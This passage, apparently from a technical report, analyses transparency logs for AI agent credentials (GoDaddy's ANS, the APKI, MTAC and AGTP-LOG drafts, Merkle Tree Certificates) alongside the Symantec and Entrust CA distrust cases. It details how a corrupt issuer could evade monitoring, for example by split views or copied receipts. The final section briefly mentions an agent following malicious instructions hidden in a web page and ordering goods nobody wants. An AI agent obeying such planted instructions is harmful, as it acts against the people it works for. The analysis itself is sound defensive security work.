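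GoDaddy describes its log as open to public audit, but its developer guide lists the request for events under an interface that requires a key from a GoDaddy developer account. The draft says checking the log must not require a login. With the key, GoDaddy would also know who was asking, so it could more easily hide an entry from Acme while showing it to everyone else.

GoDaddy could solve most of these problems by publishing the log as static files that anyone can download anonymously, as newer CT logs and Rekor v2 do. The log would be small enough to publish this way, and even a small company could read every new entry. Under the draft, a registration authority is expected to handle 1,000 registrations an hour, or 24,000 a day, while the Sectigo log described earlier grew by about 10 million entries a day.

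Public access to the log is also optional. A company can run its own registration authority and log on an internal network, where outsiders can't read the entries. That may be enough for agents that deal only with each other, but it doesn't protect customers against a false credential from that company's issuer.

### The service in late 2026

The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it intended to take on ANS. According to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring* (2026), the project formally joined on 10 November with the support of 11 organisations. The specification now consists of seven documents, which a steering committee develops in public. Their subjects include log auditing and integrity monitoring, so the committee may fill some of the gaps in the April draft.

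CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* lists Cisco, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Infoblox and Salesforce among the supporters. These companies do not necessarily run any part of the system, and there is no sign yet of a second public log. Cloudflare and DigiCert would be obvious candidates to run one because both already operate CT logs. CircleID also points out that the domain industry has a commercial interest in giving every agent a name.

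Neither the draft nor GoDaddy's description of its service mentions witnesses. Adding them may not be difficult, because the example checkpoint in HOL's specification uses a C2SP format, and the witnesses run by Google, IPng Networks and Geomys already use C2SP's protocol. GoDaddy would probably have to adapt its signatures and supply consistency proofs with each new checkpoint.

Other organisations can already experiment with an open-source version of the software, for which GoDaddy created a public repository in May (Ecosyste.ms, 2026). It includes a registry, a log and a program for checking receipts offline. In a June review cited by CircleID, the Cloud Security Alliance found that the reference implementation of ANS used mock cryptography for demonstration. That finding concerns sample code and does not show that GoDaddy's live service has the same weakness.

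GoDaddy's page doesn't list the number of registered agents. The sample proofs don't indicate it either, because HOL's comes from a log of 672 entries and the draft's from one of almost ten million. The target of 1,000 registrations an hour could become a problem if ANS grew. A company that had to fix the same security flaw in 10,000 agents would need 10,000 new registrations, which would take ten hours at that rate even if nobody else was using the service.

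## Proposed standards for logging agent credentials

Three Internet-Drafts from 2026 propose other ways to log agent credentials. *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (Sharif, 2026) adapts Certificate Transparency to certificates that last an hour. *Merkle Tree Agent Certificates (MTAC)* (Burls, 2026) has issuers sign credentials in batches instead of one at a time. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) describes a log (AGTP-LOG) of the main events in an agent's lifecycle, such as registration and revocation. All three are meant to let an agent prove that its issuer recorded its credential, but only APKI comes close to letting a company find a credential it never requested.

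Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and publication does not mean that the IETF endorses it. A draft expires after six months unless its author submits a new version. The drafts by Sharif, Hood and Burls are all individual submissions. A working group can adopt a draft and develop it into a standard, but none had adopted any of these three by November 2026.

### APKI: a receipt for every one-hour certificate

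Sharif cites a survey by the security company HID in which 16% of enterprises already issued certificates to AI agents. Under APKI, each organisation that runs agents would also run its own CA, beneath an offline root CA. Certificates would last an hour by default, and agents would renew them after 30 minutes. The earlier estimate of 480 false alarms a day is based on this schedule. Besides a name and a key, a certificate can include the services the agent may use, its spending limit, the AI model it runs on and the CA's trust score for it, from 0 to 100.

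The supplier's own CA would therefore issue the supplier's credentials. Relying parties must reject certificates from organisations they have not approved in advance. If they also keep a separate list of CAs for each organisation, then, unlike on the web, a breach at one company cannot produce credentials in another company's name. But the manufacturer would need an agreement with every supplier before their agents could do business. The supplier would also monitor itself, so its monitor should take its list of agents from a system that an intruder in the CA can't change.

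The logging rules resemble those of web browsers. The CA must submit every certificate to at least one log, and relying parties must reject any certificate without a valid log receipt, which Sharif calls a Signed Agent Timestamp. Log operators must be independent of the CAs. For sensitive operations, including financial ones, relying parties should require receipts from two independent logs, and Sharif recommends that the logs have different operators in different jurisdictions.

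Other parts of the draft do not follow these rules. The procedure for accepting another organisation's certificates includes checking the CA's signature and the trust score but not the receipt. Organisations publish their CA certificates in a file that has no place for the logs' public keys, which relying parties need to check a receipt. Sharif's sample certificate has a trust score of 75, in the range for sensitive operations, but only one receipt. The names of its CA and log both include CyberSecAI, Sharif's company, so the log does not appear to be independent.

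The sample also includes details that a public log could reveal, such as the agent's limits of £1,000 per payment and £5,000 a day, and the email address of the person responsible for it. Sharif warns that anyone could see an agent's permissions and trust score in the log. A fraudster could use the payment limits to choose an invoice amount that the agent can pay without asking for approval.

### A receipt for a different certificate

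An APKI receipt contains a hash of the certificate that the CA submitted to the log, and the CA then has to embed the receipt in that certificate. Embedding it changes the certificate, so the CA has to sign it again, and its hash no longer matches the one in the receipt. CT solves this problem with precertificates, but APKI has no equivalent. The payment agent can't recover the original certificate by removing the receipt, because the hash also covered the CA's first signature, which the payment agent never sees.

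The simplest solution would be for the agent to present the receipt alongside the certificate. Alternatively, the log could sign a hash of the certificate's contents, leaving out the receipt and the CA's signature. Until Sharif specifies one method, developers may choose different ones, and their software would reject each other's certificates. A developer might also get the software working by checking only the log's signature on the receipt and ignoring the hash. An impostor could then copy a receipt from any logged certificate into an unlogged one.

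APKI also sets no deadline for a log to add a certificate after signing its receipt. It recommends a new checkpoint every 60 seconds, but a log could publish checkpoints on time and still leave the certificate out. If a log took 24 hours to add it, as older CT logs may, a rogue one-hour certificate would expire long before a monitor could find it.

### Gossip without a protocol

Sharif's draft recommends gossip to detect split views but does not specify who should exchange checkpoints, how often, or what to do when two conflict. It also describes a split view as a CA submitting different certificates to different logs, which happens routinely on the web and does no harm. Comparing two separate logs would not reveal a real split view, so the parties would have to compare checkpoints from the same log or rely on witnesses, which APKI does not include.

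The draft also recommends accepting receipts only from logs that have passed an independent audit in the last 24 hours. A log operator who began to cheat just after an audit could continue for almost a day. The draft also gives payment agents no way to look up audit results.

APKI does more to help people act once they discover a rogue certificate. CAs must update their lists of revoked certificates at least every 60 seconds, and relying parties must have a policy of refusing certificates when they can't reach the CA's status server. If the CA itself is compromised, the root CA must be able to revoke its certificate within 60 seconds. That will be difficult if the root CA is kept offline, unless its operators prepare the revocation in advance or authorize a separate online key to issue it.

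### Merkle Tree Certificates: the log entry as the credential

APKI's problem with receipts arises because the CA signs a certificate before logging it. Merkle Tree Certificates, a proposed format for websites, combine the two steps. In the design described in *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)* (Benjamin, 2025), each CA would keep its own log of the certificates it issues. The CA would sign checkpoints of the log rather than individual entries, and signing a checkpoint would certify every entry it covers. A website's certificate would consist of the site's details, an inclusion proof and the signatures needed to check that proof.

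A certificate of this kind can't exist outside a Merkle tree, but an intruder with the CA's key could build a second tree that contains a rogue entry and show it only to the victim. This split view replaces the unlogged certificate as the method of attack, so the first of the four conditions now depends on the second. Browsers would need countersignatures from other organisations on each checkpoint. Some would be witnesses, and others would be mirrors, which also keep a full copy of the log.

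Mirrors would also reduce how much data monitors have to download. Each CT log has its own tree, so a monitor has to download every log, even though many certificates appear in several. Mirrors of one CA's log must match, so a monitor can read each entry from any one of them and skip the other copies.

According to the IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), the design reduces the overhead of logging when certificates are short-lived and signatures have to resist quantum computers. In an optional feature, browsers could download selected "landmark" checkpoints in advance, and websites could then send those browsers certificates without signatures. This would be of little use to agents, because *Merkle Tree Certificates* suggests choosing a landmark about once an hour, and a one-hour credential might expire before the first landmark that includes it reaches the relying party.

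The IETF's PLANTS working group is developing Merkle Tree Certificates. The IETF's *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)* lists version 08 of the draft, dated 1 November 2026. The draft has more support than the three agent drafts but is not yet a standard. Burls notes that the group's charter covers web certificates rather than agents.

### How MTAC issues a batch

MTAC applies the same method of issuing certificates to agents:

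1. The CA collects requests for a set period. For each one it writes a leaf, a record with six fields: the format version, the agent's identifier, its sponsor's identifier, its permissions, and the start and end of its validity.
2. It hashes each leaf together with a fingerprint of its own public key, which ties the leaf to that CA.
3. When the period ends, it builds a Merkle tree from the hashes and signs the root, the number of leaves and the time.
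4. A witness with a different key signs a short note containing the same root, number and time.
5. Each agent receives its leaf, an inclusion proof and the signed root.

The relying party can check the proof and the CA's signature without contacting anyone. Checking the witness's signature is optional.

Signing credentials in batches greatly reduces the number of signatures a CA has to make. MTAC uses the quantum-resistant scheme ML-DSA-65, whose signatures are 3,309 bytes each. If a company had 10,000 agents that renewed their credentials every half hour, signing each credential separately would take 480,000 signatures a day, or about 1.6 gigabytes. Signing one batch every half hour would take 48 signatures a day, or about 159 kilobytes. Each batched credential would also need an inclusion proof of up to 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, which adds at most 215 megabytes a day across all the agents.

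None of the six fields is for a public key, but the CA can add a fingerprint of the agent's key to the list of permissions. The relying party can then ask the agent to prove that it holds the key. Without that fingerprint, anyone with a copy of the credential can use it, so a dishonest website could copy any visiting agent's credential and impersonate that agent elsewhere, without any rogue issuance.

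Burls acknowledges several other limits. The applicant declares the permissions, so a $50,000 spending limit in a leaf does not mean that the issuer approved it. The credential provides no evidence of what the agent did after receiving it. MTAC also has no revocation. Burls suggests that a future version could leave an agent out of the next batch and let its current credential expire, but this would not stop a payment made before the expiry.

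Burls also states that the witness does not prevent split views. Unlike a CT log, MTAC builds a new tree for each batch, and neither the signed root nor the witness's note contains a batch number. If the manufacturer and the supplier compared two different roots, the CA could claim that they came from two ordinary batches. MTAC has no consistency proofs to check that claim.

The witness separately signs the highest batch number it has seen. This can reveal that the CA has removed recent batches, but not that it showed different batches to different people. One company may run both the CA and the witness, and Burls warns that the witness then adds no independence.

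### Why a monitor needs the full list

Even an honest MTAC log would not let the supplier find a rogue credential. Suppose a batch has the same eight entries as the earlier example, with the supplier's genuine credential at e2 and the rogue one at e6. The supplier receives e2 and the three hashes in its inclusion proof: h1, h34 and h5678. The rogue credential is under h5678, but the supplier cannot tell from that hash what that half of the tree contains. The supplier knows from the signed root that the batch has seven other entries, but it has no way to request them through MTAC.

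To guess the contents of e6, the supplier would need to guess the impostor's permissions and the exact start and end times, and it would still need h5 and h78 to test each guess. Meanwhile, the payment agent receives e6 with a valid proof and accepts it.

MTAC allows CAs to publish their roots on a public ledger, but this does not help the supplier because the ledger would not contain the entries. Cloudflare could have found Fina's certificates with a better monitor, but no monitor could find rogue credentials from the roots alone.

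A corrupt issuer would leave the rogue credential out of any search page it offered, so the supplier needs a list whose completeness it can check. CT and the private log from Graz University of Technology let anyone download all the entries, while key transparency gives each name one place to check.

MTAC could use the CT method with little overhead. Burls's sample leaf takes 138 bytes, so a file with all 10,000 leaves in a batch would be about 1.4 megabytes. A monitor could download the file, rebuild the tree and check that its root matched the signed one. The CA would also have to sign a batch number with each root, so that monitors could tell when a batch was missing or had two versions.

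APKI bases its logs on CT, whose logs let anyone download the entries. The draft does not define the requests monitors would use, so developers would have to copy them from CT as well.

### AGTP-LOG: an issuer's record of its own decisions

AGTP-LOG belongs to the Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP), Hood's proposed protocol for communication between agents. The issuer, called a governance platform, signs a permanent document, the Agent Genesis, that establishes an agent's identity. The hash of this document becomes the agent's identifier. The log records when the platform issues, revokes, suspends, reinstates or deprecates an identity, so a relying party could use it to learn an agent's current status as well as its origin.

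The platform runs the log, signs every entry and accepts no entries from anyone else. Hood argues that this prevents an agent from falsifying its own history, but in rogue issuance the problem lies with the platform, which would be keeping the record of its own conduct. Hood acknowledges that a compromised platform could log a fraudulent agent, backdate entries or run two versions of the log. The draft leaves the rules for witnesses and monitors to a later version.

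A log receipt contains an inclusion proof in the SCITT format, which ANS also uses. If the log is unreachable, the relying party may rely on this receipt and the last checkpoint it trusts. This is safer than the fallback in ANS because the agent must still prove that it is in the log. When the log is available, the relying party is supposed to get the checkpoint directly from the log. This lets the platform see who is requesting the checkpoint, which would help the platform maintain a split view.

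*AGTP* (Hood, 2026) makes logging optional even for agents at its highest trust level. It recognises three equivalent ways to reach that level, and one is a check that the agent's owner controls a domain name. An intruder at the platform might claim to have made that check and so avoid the log. To get the protection of logging, a payment agent would have to require it explicitly rather than accept every agent at the highest level.

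The draft also has a circular dependency like APKI's. A log entry must contain the Agent Genesis and the identifier computed from it, and the log must check that they match. But the platform has to embed the entry's receipt in the Agent Genesis before it computes the identifier, and it can't get that receipt until the entry exists. Hood could solve this by leaving the receipt out of the data that the platform hashes.

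Monitors can request receipts, proofs and checkpoints from the log, but not the entries. They could collect every entry's hash by requesting an inclusion proof for each position, because these proofs contain the hashes of neighbouring entries. In a log of 10,000 entries, a supplier with three of its own would learn that 9,997 others existed, but not whether any of them used its name.

*AGTP Agent Certificate Extension* (Hood, 2026) proposes a separate log for the optional certificates that AGTP agents can use. The log is not yet operating, and for now relying parties must not base trust decisions on whether a certificate has a log receipt. An unlogged rogue certificate would therefore work as well as a genuine one. The planned log entries include each certificate's serial number but not its public key, so a corrupt issuer could reuse a genuine serial number with an impostor's key, and the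 owner would see nothing unfamiliar in the log.

Each entry in the certificate log would also have a revocation status that changes when the platform revokes the certificate, but an append-only log doesn't allow changes to existing entries. AGTP-LOG handles revocation correctly by adding a new entry. In May, Hood wrote that AGTP-LOG would replace the certificate log, but the June version of the certificate draft still includes the certificate log.

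### The designs against the four conditions

| Design | The rogue credential is logged | Everyone sees the same log | Someone recognises the entry as false | Someone can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APKI | Required, but the receipt does not match the final certificate | Gossip recommended but not defined | Owners should monitor, but the draft defines no way to read entries | Revocation lists updated every minute; the root CA can revoke a CA |
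| Merkle Tree Certificates | Built into issuance | Witnesses and mirrors countersign | Monitors can read every entry | Browser makers can remove the CA |
| MTAC | Built into issuance | No protection against split views | Not possible, because nobody can list the entries | No revocation; the credential has to expire |
| AGTP-LOG | Only if the relying party requires it | Consistency proofs, but no rules yet for witnesses | Not possible, because nobody can list the entries | The platform can revoke, but may be at fault |

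Merkle Tree Certificates have the strongest design, but adapting them to agents would require a new kind of leaf, someone to run the witnesses and mirrors, and an organisation like a browser maker to decide which issuers relying parties should accept. APKI could become workable sooner if Sharif corrected the receipt, copied CT's method of reading entries and added witnesses.

### Running code and patents

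MTAC is the only one of the three agent drafts with published software for checking its credentials. Burls tested version 0.1.3 in July, and it accepted a genuine batch and rejected a corrupted signature, a substituted CA key and an altered leaf. But it does not check the witness's signature or require the agent to prove that it holds its key, so a relying party that used this program alone would accept a stolen copy of any valid credential. The CA's software publishes batch roots on an Ethereum test network, using a key meant for development.

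Sharif reports no implementation of APKI. Hood mentions existing software that keeps private records of each agent's events, but no public log in operation.

Burls also describes CIRISVerify, a published program with a stronger defence against split views than MTAC's. It requires a set number of independently keyed witnesses to countersign each checkpoint. However, its log records when agents' licences are checked, not when they are issued, so a false licence would presumably leave no entry until someone checked it. A draft by Coetzee, which Burls lists among related work, has an outside witness countersign a log of decisions to authorise agents' actions. Such a log might expose misuse of a genuine credential.

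Hood has pending patent applications that may cover two parts of the AGTP certificate draft: how a certificate fixes an agent's permissions and how a platform ends an agent's active connections after revocation. Hood offers developers a royalty-free licence for both. The patent notice does not mention the log. The APKI and MTAC drafts contain no patent statements, although the IETF keeps a separate register of patent claims.

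### IETF discussions up to November 2026

The IETF has discussed agents at length, but mostly subjects other than credential logs. At its July meeting in Vienna, participants considered forming a working group on communication between agents. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) records a non-binding show of hands of 154 to 51 in favour, but 38 people thought the proposed scope was correct and 124 did not. The organisers left identity to the existing OAuth group, which works on delegated access to online services, and the WIMSE group, which works on software identities. The draft minutes do not mention credential logs.

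One participant, Naveed Ihsanullah, objected that the credentials those groups work on expire, while an audit has to identify who was responsible for an agent long afterwards. An append-only log could help because its entries outlast the credentials. Ihsanullah has also written a draft that proposes publishing long-term identities for agents in a log modelled on CT.

*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a separate proposal concerning records of what agents do across different services. A related IETF draft, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), would include log receipts in those records. Thomas Fossati commented in May that the proposal overlapped considerably with the work of OAuth, WIMSE and other groups, according to a message in the thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026). The IETF declined Kühlewind's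 request for a session at the July meeting, but AUDIT had one in San Francisco in November, as Flanagan reports. Records of agent activity would complement an issuance log rather than replace it.

OAuth and WIMSE also held a joint session in San Francisco. According to Flanagan, participants discussed whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it, a question that becomes harder when an agent creates subagents for parts of a task. The answer would affect any log of agent credentials. APKI names each running copy, so the owner's records would have to change whenever an agent started a subagent. A log that named only the software would be smaller and easier to check, but it would not reveal a copy that the owner had never started.

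## After detection: distrust, delay and abuses that leave no entry

An owner who finds a rogue agent credential in a log needs relying parties to stop accepting it and, if the issuer is at fault, to stop trusting the issuer too. On the web, browser makers can do both. They distrust a CA by removing it from their browser's list of trusted CAs, as they did with Symantec, once one of the largest CAs, and Entrust, a smaller one. CT logs supplied evidence in both cases, but distrust took months or years to take effect.

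### Symantec: from one certificate to 30,000

On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand signed a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the CT logs (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*). Chrome had required CAs to log extended validation (EV) certificates, for which the CA also checks the applicant's legal identity, since January, and this precertificate was for one. In discussions with Symantec, Google traced it to an internal test. The precertificate was valid for only one day, so it had expired by the time Google announced it on 18 September.

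Symantec then disclosed 23 test certificates it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015) replied in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found several more in the CT logs with a few minutes' work. After another audit, Symantec reported a further 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for unregistered domains. It also maintained that no test certificates had left its network, but Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* points out that one for www.google.com was in the public logs.

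Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, not only EV ones. It asked Symantec to explain why its own audit had missed the certificates Google found, and to hire an outside security auditor. The auditor had to check whether employees could have obtained certificates for keys they controlled, and whether Symantec had protected its internal records from tampering.

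A second investigation began on 19 January 2017, when a post on Mozilla's public mailing list reported more questionable certificates. Symantec had let four outside companies vet applicants and issue certificates under its name. One of them, CrossCert in Korea, had wrongly issued 127 certificates, some for domains that neither company controlled. By March, the Chrome team estimated that at least 30,000 certificates were affected, including some whose vetting was merely in doubt. According to Mozilla, Symantec promised to recheck more than 10,000 certificates from CrossCert, and any of the 20,000 or more from the other three companies if it found faults in how they had vetted applicants.

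Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates. These had made up more than 30% of all valid certificates in January 2015, and the Chrome team feared that distrusting them all at once would cause so many errors that people would learn to ignore security warnings. The table combines the stages listed in Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* with the release dates in Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018).

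| Chrome release | Symantec certificates it stopped trusting |
|---|---|
| Chrome 65, early 2018 | Those issued after 1 December 2017 |
| Chrome 66, April 2018 | Those issued before 1 June 2016 |
| Chrome 70, from October 2018 | All the rest from Symantec's old systems |

Chromium describes the certificates that Symantec issued before June 2016, when it had to start logging everything, as the most at risk. Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, which was to take over issuance by December 2017. Full distrust began 21 months after the post on Mozilla's list, though companies could exempt their own computers from it until January 2019.

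### Entrust: distrust without a rogue certificate

On 4 March 2024, Ryan Dickson told Entrust that more than ten of its EV certificates lacked a required link to the company's statement of its practices. Dickson worked on Chrome's list of trusted CAs but was writing in a personal capacity. Entrust found the same fault in every EV certificate it had issued since changing their format the previous year, as its employee Paul van Brouwershaven (2024) reported in *Entrust: EV TLS Certificate cPSuri missing*. The missing link did not help anyone impersonate a website, but industry rules required Entrust to revoke the certificates within five days.

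Entrust refused at first, kept issuing certificates with the fault, and proposed changing the rule instead. Others in the public discussion used the logs to check on it, and one posted a link to a newly issued faulty certificate. When Entrust published a list of 24,246 affected certificates, another participant counted at least 25,086 in public records, and Entrust corrected its list several times before reaching 26,653. Entrust stopped issuing faulty certificates only after Dickson wrote again, this time on behalf of Chrome. By 1 May it had revoked about 55% of the affected certificates, according to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024).

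Mozilla's page describes 15 incidents from those three months. Only three involved faults in the certificates themselves, which a log can reveal. The other 12 concerned late revocation, slow replies to problem reports, mistakes in Entrust's published documents and errors in its revocation data. Most of the evidence for these came from Entrust's own incident reports and the public questions that followed.

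In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), Google justified its distrust by citing six years of such reports, during which Entrust had repeatedly failed to make the improvements it promised. Ben Wilson (2024) of Mozilla gave Entrust until 7 June to submit a credible plan for regaining trust. On 31 July, he wrote in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* that Entrust's new commitments did not differ meaningfully from those it had made in 2020 and since broken. Writing for Entrust in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) expressed disappointment and said the company could still meet its customers' needs.

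Chrome rejected Entrust certificates issued after 11 November 2024, and Firefox rejected those issued after 30 November. Both browsers were to keep accepting older certificates until they expired. The logs had helped outsiders count the faulty certificates, but Entrust lost the browsers' trust mainly because it had to answer for each failure in public. An issuer of agent credentials that kept a perfect log but had no duty to answer complaints would face much less pressure.

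### Who can punish an issuer

Browser makers could punish Symantec and Entrust because browser makers controlled the lists of trusted CAs and customers could switch to other CAs. Google told Entrust's customers to get new certificates from one of the many other CAs that Chrome accepted. In 2025, it distrusted certificates that Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock issued after 31 July and gave their customers the same advice, as SecurityWeek reported in *Chrome to Distrust Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock Certificates*.

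In the 2026 eMudhra case, Chrome immediately blocked the compromised keys and then removed one of eMudhra's two root certificates. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) then announced a cut-off date for the other. eMudhra had not convinced the Chrome team that the danger was limited to the known weak keys, although it had already decided to leave the business.

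Relying parties that deal with agents have no equivalent of a browser maker. If one manufacturer dropped a popular issuer on its own, it would turn away honest suppliers, who would probably blame the manufacturer. The Chrome team similarly said of Symantec that when only one browser distrusts a CA, people often blame the browser for the resulting errors. Manufacturers would find it easier to act together, through a shared list of acceptable issuers.

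### Removing a sole issuer

Suppose a single issuer vets every agent and its credentials last an hour. If relying parties stopped accepting that issuer, no agent would have a usable credential, so honest suppliers could not send invoices or take orders. The issuer would know this, so the threat of removal would do little to deter it, however clear the evidence in the log. Symantec had less than a third of the market in 2017, yet browser makers gave its customers more than a year to leave. They removed DigiNotar, a much smaller CA, within about a week, but attackers were already using its certificates, so market share does not explain the whole difference.

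The most direct remedy is to have several issuers whose credentials use the same format. Switching between them could be faster than on the web, because agents with hourly credentials already renew them automatically. Entrust said that its customers, many of them banks and governments, generally managed their EV certificates by hand. Another participant in the discussion replied that other CAs had revoked 2.7 million certificates in five days. For agents, the slow step would be vetting, so a supplier should complete it with a second issuer before the first one fails. But each additional issuer could also sign rogue credentials, so relying parties should accept a supplier's credentials only from the issuers it has chosen.

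Another remedy is to distrust only credentials issued after a set date, as Chrome and Firefox did with Entrust. Web certificates could last up to 398 days at the time, so Entrust's customers had as much as 13 months to replace them. If an agent's credentials last an hour, its owner would have only an hour. To allow more time, relying parties would have to announce the date several weeks ahead, and the issuer would keep signing until then. That delay may be acceptable when an issuer has been careless, but not when someone has stolen its key.

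The issuer must also be unable to falsify the date. Ayer (2024), in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, pointed out that Firefox relied on the issue date in the certificate, which a dishonest CA could backdate. Chrome used the time in the SCT, which the CA could backdate only with help from the logs. Ayer found that most other programs using Mozilla's list would ignore the cut-off and accept new Entrust certificates, while some would reject even the old ones. Google had added a setting to Chrome that let website operators simulate the change in advance, and developers of agent software would need something similar.

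A log would also allow a narrower restriction. After the cut-off, relying parties could accept a renewal from the suspect issuer only if the same agent name and key were in the log before the trouble began. Existing agents could keep working, and relying parties would refuse an impostor with a new key. The supplier could not add agents or change keys until it moved to another issuer, and the method would not work for suppliers that create a new key at every renewal.

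Relying parties could also insist that another organisation take over the signing. DigiCert did this for Symantec, and Entrust arranged for SSL.com to validate domains and issue certificates while Entrust vetted the applicants. Chrome limited certificates based on Symantec's old vetting to 13 months. A sole issuer of agent credentials could choose a successor in advance and regularly give it copies of the vetting records. If a thief had stolen the issuer's key but the company was honest, relying parties could block only that key. The issuer could then renew every agent's credential with a new key, perhaps within an hour.

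### A one-hour credential and a two-hour review

Even when someone has the power to act, the credential may expire before they can. In the payment example, suppose the issuer signs a one-hour credential for the supplier's impostor. The log publishes it after one minute, the supplier's monitor reads it ten minutes later, and a person then needs two hours to establish that it is rogue.

| Hours and minutes after signing | Event |
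|---|---|
| 0:00 | The issuer signs the credential, and the impostor can use it |
| 0:01 | The entry appears in the log |
| 0:11 | The supplier's monitor reads the entry and sends an alert |
| 1:00 | The credential expires |
| 2:11 | A person confirms that the credential is rogue |

The impostor has a full hour to obtain the $50,000. The supplier confirms the fraud 71 minutes after the credential expires, when revoking it achieves nothing. The false google.com precertificate of 2015 had also expired before Google announced it.

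The entry is still evidence of which issuer signed the credential and when, so the supplier can ask its customers to check any payments they made during that hour. A bank may still be able to stop a transfer. If the impostor has been getting a new credential every hour, the third one is in use when the review ends, and the supplier can have it blocked 49 minutes before it expires. The record may also deter an issuer that would lose customers if it became known for rogue credentials, though the deterrent is weaker for a sole issuer.

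If the monitor automatically signalled relying parties to refuse the credential as soon as it read the log entry, the impostor would have 11 minutes instead of 60. Almost all of those 11 minutes would be spent waiting for the monitor to read the entry, so reading new entries every 30 seconds would cut the total to about a minute and a half. Payment agents could reduce the remaining risk by holding large payments until the credential had been in the log for 15 minutes without an objection.

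An intruder who controlled the issuer could respond by obtaining a new credential every ten minutes, so there would always be one the monitor had not yet read. After the first alert, the monitor would therefore have to ask relying parties to refuse all new credentials in the supplier's name from that issuer. This would also stop the supplier's genuine agents when their current credentials expired, unless the supplier had a second issuer.

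### What false alarms would cost

Blocking agents before anyone investigates would make each of the 480 daily false alarms at the company with 10,000 agents more disruptive. Suppose the alarms come from random gaps in its records and each one blocks an agent for the two hours that a review takes. On average, 40 agents would be blocked at any moment, and the company would lose 960 hours of agent time a day, or 0.4% of the total.

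Relying parties could reduce the loss by blocking only the suspect credential rather than the agent's name. An agent that renews its credential after 30 minutes would be blocked for about 19 minutes, from the alert until the renewal. The daily loss would fall to 152 hours. Even so, if the company had one rogue credential a year, the monitor would block 175,200 genuine credentials for each rogue one.

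Some false alarms come from outsourced work. The Hacker News (2016) reported that Facebook's monitor detected unexpected certificates for several fb.com addresses within an hour. Facebook's security team later found that one of its hosting vendors had requested them. If the monitor had automatically blocked the certificates, it would have cut visitors off from genuine Facebook sites.

Automatic blocking also creates a new risk, because anyone who could send block requests in the supplier's name could stop it from trading, even without being able to impersonate it. Relying parties should accept only block requests signed with a key that the supplier has registered for this purpose. They could also limit the damage from false or malicious alerts by pausing only large payments and changes to bank details, while still answering price enquiries and accepting small orders.

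### Refusals and delays

An issuer can also harm an agent's owner by refusing to issue a credential, for example because the owner is a competitor or has criticised the issuer. A log of issued credentials would not show that the owner had applied.

Delay can be just as effective. If an agent asks for a renewal with 30 minutes left on its credential and the issuer waits two hours, the agent cannot work for 90 minutes. The log would show a gap between the agent's credentials, but the same gap would appear if the owner had switched the agent off.

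A log of applications and refusals could expose both. The applicant would send a hash of its application to an independent log and get a dated receipt. The issuer would then have to log its decision and the reason for it within a set time. The applicant has to make the first entry because an issuer could leave out the applications it did not want to explain. To avoid doubling the volume of the log, owners could log a renewal request only if the issuer had not answered within, say, five minutes.

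Such a log would prove that the issuer was late or had refused, but not that it was wrong to refuse. An issuer may rightly turn away a fraudster, whose complaint would look much like an honest company's. Someone would have to examine the evidence behind each disputed decision. Mozilla's public tracker already serves part of this purpose for CAs. It showed that Entrust took about 43 hours to publish a preliminary report on its faulty certificates, when the rules allowed 24.

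### Delisting decided in private

An agent can lose its customers while its credential remains valid. A directory might stop listing the agent, or the maintainers of a list of acceptable issuers might remove the agent's issuer, and neither step changes the issuance log.

Browser makers have differed in how openly they make such decisions. Google and Mozilla publicly explained why they were distrusting Entrust and set the dates months ahead. In 2017 the Chrome team wrote that neither Microsoft nor Apple announced changes in trust before making them.

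Another log would work fairly well here. The maintainers of a directory or list would log each new version, and relying parties' software would accept only logged versions. An issuer or agent owner could then see a removal immediately and ask for the reason, though the maintainers might give a false one. The log also would not record a manufacturer's private decision to stop dealing with one supplier's agents, which the manufacturer is usually free to make.

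### Careless vetting, recorded correctly

A log can accurately record a credential that the issuer should never have approved. At CrossCert, some employees overrode warnings in Symantec's issuing system, and Symantec had no procedure for reviewing the overrides. CrossCert also kept incomplete records of its telephone checks, so nobody could confirm that the checks were done properly. Log entries for these certificates would still have been accurate, since the certificates existed and carried a valid signature. The certificates didn't show which outside company had vetted them, which made it harder to tell how far the problem extended.

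Symantec had supervised these companies mainly through yearly audits. It said CrossCert's auditors could not have caught the 127 certificates, because CrossCert had issued all of them either years before the audits in question or after them.

Issuers could also log which organisation vetted each agent's owner, what checks it made and whether anyone overrode a warning, along with a hash of the evidence. An auditor could later ask for the evidence and compare it with the hash, so the issuer could not invent documents after a complaint. But an employee could still record a telephone call that never took place. To catch this, the auditor would have to contact some of the applicants or submit false applications as a test.

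### Stolen agent keys and harmful acts

A thief who copies an agent's private key leaves no new entry in the issuance log. If the agent creates a new key for each hourly credential, the stolen key stops working within an hour. A thief who can also request renewals would leave extra entries for a monitor to find.

Relying parties could help the supplier detect the theft sooner, without a public log of every signature, by sending it a signed notice of each large payment or change of bank details. The notices would go to an address that the agent cannot alter, and the supplier could compare them with its own accounts. They can stay private because the supplier is the one that can recognise a false payment, but this works only if relying parties send them.

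The supplier's genuine agent can also cause harm. It might charge too much, or follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page and order goods that nobody wants. The issuance log would be correct in both cases. A log of agents' actions, like those under discussion at the IETF, could help establish what each agent did. For example, if both agents signed an order and logged its hash, neither side could later change the price. The manufacturer could use that record to dispute an invoice that differed from the order. But if its own agent had agreed to an inflated price, the log would only confirm the agreement.
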